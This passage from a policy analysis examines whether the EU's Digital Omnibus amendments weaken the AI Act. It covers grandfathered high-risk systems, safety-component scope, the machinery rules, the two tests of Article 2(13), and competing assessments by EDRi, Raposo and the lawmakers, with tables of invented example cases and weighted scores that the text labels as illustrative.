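For some systems, the loss will last much longer. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. Lawmakers moved this cut-off along with the start date. The table shows how this applies to a recruitment tool that a company sells to private employers.

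| First sale | Under the 2024 Act | Under the amended Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Exempt until redesigned | Exempt until redesigned |
| March 2027 | Duties from the first sale | Exempt until redesigned |
| March 2028 | Duties from the first sale | Duties from the first sale |

The developer of the second tool can keep selling it in 2030 without ever carrying out the high-risk duties. Under Recital 39, one lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. ECNL expects developers of non-compliant systems to rush them to market before December 2027. The exemption may matter less for software that changes every few months, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Even with these limits, counting the loss as sixteen months probably understates it.

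### Scope changes that nobody can mark yet

The old definition of a safety component covered any part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Lawmakers kept both criteria but added that a part performs a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that slows a lift to save electricity counts only if a fault could trap or injure passengers.

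This exception protects most of the old scope. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, accepts that the exception is important but predicts that developers will describe risky systems as mere optimisation. Inspectors could check this by examining a sample of the products that developers have left out of scope.

The change for machinery is harder to judge. The AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machines. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, at "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own duties for products now begin on the same date, so if the Commission writes the requirements well, workers will be about as safe from a malfunctioning robot as they would have been with the Act applying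 directly.

EDRi objects that machinery law deals with injuries, while AI in a machine can also monitor workers, set their pace and assign tasks unfairly. The list of provisions the Commission has to carry over partly supports this objection. It includes risk management, human oversight, logs and incident reports, but not Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. National labour law may fill the gap in some countries. Until the Commission adopts the new rules, a reviewer can only record the change as unresolved and set a date to look again.

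The amendments let more companies process sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find out whether their AI discriminates. People may gain protection from discrimination and lose some privacy. Anyone judging whether this change makes the policy stronger or weaker has to decide which matters more, so the answer will stay disputed even with all the facts.

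### How Article 2(13) combines two tests

The amendments also contain a rule for judging later reductions in duties. Many products fall under both the AI Act and an older safety law, so a manufacturer may have to do similar work twice. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular duties for AI in such products if two conditions are met.

Under condition (a), which applies provision by provision, the product law must contain requirements that give "an equivalent or higher level of protection" compared with the AI Act duty in question. Under condition (b), which is an overall test, the limitation must not "reduce the overall level of protection provided for by this Regulation". Both conditions must hold, because they are joined by "and". Three invented cases about medical devices illustrate each condition.

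| Medical device law compared with the AI Act | (a) | (b) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good on risk management | Met | Met | The Commission may limit the AI Act's risk management duty |
| Worse on logs, much better on risk management | Not met for logs | Perhaps met | The AI Act's duty on logs stays |
| Equally detailed logs, but in a form the supervising doctor cannot read | Met | Not met | The AI Act's duty on logs stays |

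In the second case, an overall test alone might have allowed good risk management to make up for poor logs, which condition (a) prevents. In the third, the logs are as good as before when considered alone, but the doctor needs them to oversee the system, so a second safeguard would fail along with the first. Comparing provisions one at a time can miss such links, and condition (b) is meant to cover them. Together, the two conditions come close to a strict dominance test backed by an overall check. They are also clearer than the clause between the EU and the United Kingdom, which does not specify whether gains in one area can offset losses in another.

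Condition (a) is still ambiguous because it refers to protecting "health, safety or fundamental rights". A product law might match the AI Act on patients' safety but contain nothing about discrimination. If the "or" means that equivalence on safety is enough, only condition (b) prevents the removal of a duty that served both safety and fundamental rights.

The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 whether the conditions hold, using delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Each act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the national governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Court of Justice could annul an act that fails the conditions. But Article 2(13) does not require an independent comparison or a published table of the duties on each side, so outsiders may get little more than the Commission's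 conclusion.

Lawmakers did not apply this test to their amendments. The change to staff training would have failed condition (a), because it gave companies no equivalent duty to replace the old one.

### No reduction, a rollback, or a cosmetic change

The lawmakers state their position in the recitals, the reasons they attach to a law, which are not binding on their own. In Recital 2, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they promise simplification "without reducing the level of protection" that the Act's provisions "seek to achieve". On this view, the relevant measure is the protection people will have once the whole Act applies, which a later start does not change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year of full application.

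Recital 40 adds the practical argument that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason, because technical standards and national authorities were late. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the law could have applied without the standards, since companies can show in other ways that they comply. But it could not have applied properly without enforcement structures in the member states, which were not fully in place. In Euronews (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents the companies that assess products, pointed out that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Without those authorities, no assessment company could get the official status it needs.

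So the postponed duties might have protected few people in their first months. But the governments that were late in appointing authorities also sit in the Council, which approved the delay. Late appointments, like a regulator's lack of staff, may be a good reason for a change, but they don't make the change a recalibration. The claim that protection has not fallen lacks evidence. The Jacques Delors Centre found that the Commission had published no impact assessment of its proposal, only estimates of what companies and administrations would save. The Commission did not examine how the delay might harm the people these systems judge.

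EDRi calls the result "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". It compares the new text with the enacted text clause by clause, and by that measure it is right about the start dates, staff training and the register. EDRi also credits lawmakers with keeping the register itself and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. Some of its complaints concern procedure, such as the lack of public consultation and the use of a simplification package to make political choices. Those complaints may be justified, but a flawed procedure can still produce a stronger law.

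The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raposo praises the ban on intimate imagery for closing a real gap, but argues that the other changes postpone the Act's problems without solving them, because the standards cover sectors too different for one text, qualified assessors are scarce, and it is unclear which authority is responsible for what. A company waiting for a standard today may still be waiting in December 2027. The law firm Noerr also sees few changes, and its *Digital Omnibus* (2026) concludes that the package misses its aim of promoting innovation.

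Raposo makes a good case that the delay does little for companies. It could still harm the public, because a postponement that is useless to a confused developer can leave a rejected job applicant without safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's whole deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the law is as strong as before, since each side measures something different.

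### Duties in force and duties enacted

A reviewer who counts only duties that already applied on 26 July 2026, the day before the amendments, gets a much milder result than one who counts every duty lawmakers had enacted.

| Change | Compared with duties in force | Compared with duties enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later start for high-risk duties | No loss | Loss |
| Staff training | Loss | Loss |
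| Register | No loss | Loss |
| Safety components and machinery | No loss | Disputed |
| New bans | Gain | Gain |
| AI Office powers | Gain | Gain |

If the baseline is the duties already in force, the only rollback is to staff training, plus the wider use of sensitive data for anyone who counts that as a loss. But this result depends heavily on timing. If the amendments had entered into force a week later, on 3 August, the duties for recruitment and policing systems would already have applied, and suspending them would have been the largest loss in the package. The text of the amendments would have been the same, so the law as enacted seems the better baseline here too.

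### Dominance and two sets of weights

Under both baselines, the amended Act is stronger on banned uses and weaker on staff training, so the two versions are incomparable by dominance. The amended Act would pass a treaty rule that a new policy "must not be weaker" but fail a rule that it "must be at least as strong". The baseline affects how much lawmakers would have to change to meet the second rule. If only duties in force count, restoring the old training duty would nearly be enough. If enacted duties count, lawmakers would also have to restore the old start dates, the register entries and the fines, and wait for the machinery rules.

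Judging whether the gains offset the losses requires numbers. The scores below are invented and run from −2 for a large loss to +2 for a large gain. The first set of weights might suit someone who worries mainly about automated decisions on jobs and benefits, and the second might suit someone who worries mainly about fake intimate images.

| | Score, duties enacted | Score, duties in force | First weights | Second weights |
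| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on developers and users | −2 | −1 | 40% | 20% |
| Products covered | −1 | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Banned uses | +2 | +2 | 20% | 40% |
| Enforcement | +1 | +1 | 20% | 30% |

| Baseline | Result with first weights | Result with second weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties enacted | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Duties in force | +0.2 | +0.9 |

If duties enacted are the baseline, changing the weights can change whether the package counts as a regression. So can changing the baseline while keeping the first weights. The enforcement score is also uncertain, because some of the AI Office's new powers were taken from national authorities. If the Office never gets the staff to use its powers and the score drops to 0, the +0.2 also disappears.

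AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* rejects this kind of offsetting, arguing that "a headline ban should not distract" from the delays and loopholes in the same deal. The objection is reasonable here because the gains and losses fall on different people. The ban helps a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her, but not an applicant whom a faulty recruitment tool rejects. If gains may offset losses only where they address the same danger, the ban does not count when judging the changes to high-risk systems. The AI Office's powers could still offset a little of the loss, but only for systems it supervises. National authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

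### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would anyone have enforced the high-risk duties from August 2026? | Fact | Which national authorities had staff and legal powers that month |
| How many systems will stay exempt because of the delay? | Fact | A count in 2028 of systems first sold during the 16 months |
| Will machinery law protect workers as well as the AI Act would have? | Fact, once "as well" has a meaning | A comparison of the finished rules |
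| Does a duty count before it starts? | Definition | The agreement's baseline clause |
| Is the level of protection what people have now or what they will have in 2028? | Definition | The agreement's wording |
| Can a new ban make up for a delayed duty? | Definition | A rule on offsetting |

EDRi and the lawmakers hardly disagree about the facts, since both know the dates and what the new text omits. Learning how many countries could have enforced the duties in 2026 wouldn't settle their dispute. EDRi could still truthfully say that the enacted text had become weaker even if none could have enforced them, and the lawmakers could still say that people will have the same protection in 2028 even if every country had been ready. Raposo's position is easier to test, because "cosmetic" would be hard to defend if a count in 2028 found hundreds of recruitment and policing tools that had escaped the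 duties for good.

The verdict also depends on the agreement's purpose. Most of the changes affect ordinary AI in offices, factories and public services, and much of what EDRi wants to protect is privacy and fair treatment. An agreement limited to severe harm from the most capable models would cover almost none of that. Its reviewers would look mainly at the AI Office's new powers over systems that developers build on their own models, and would probably find that the EU had strengthened its policy.
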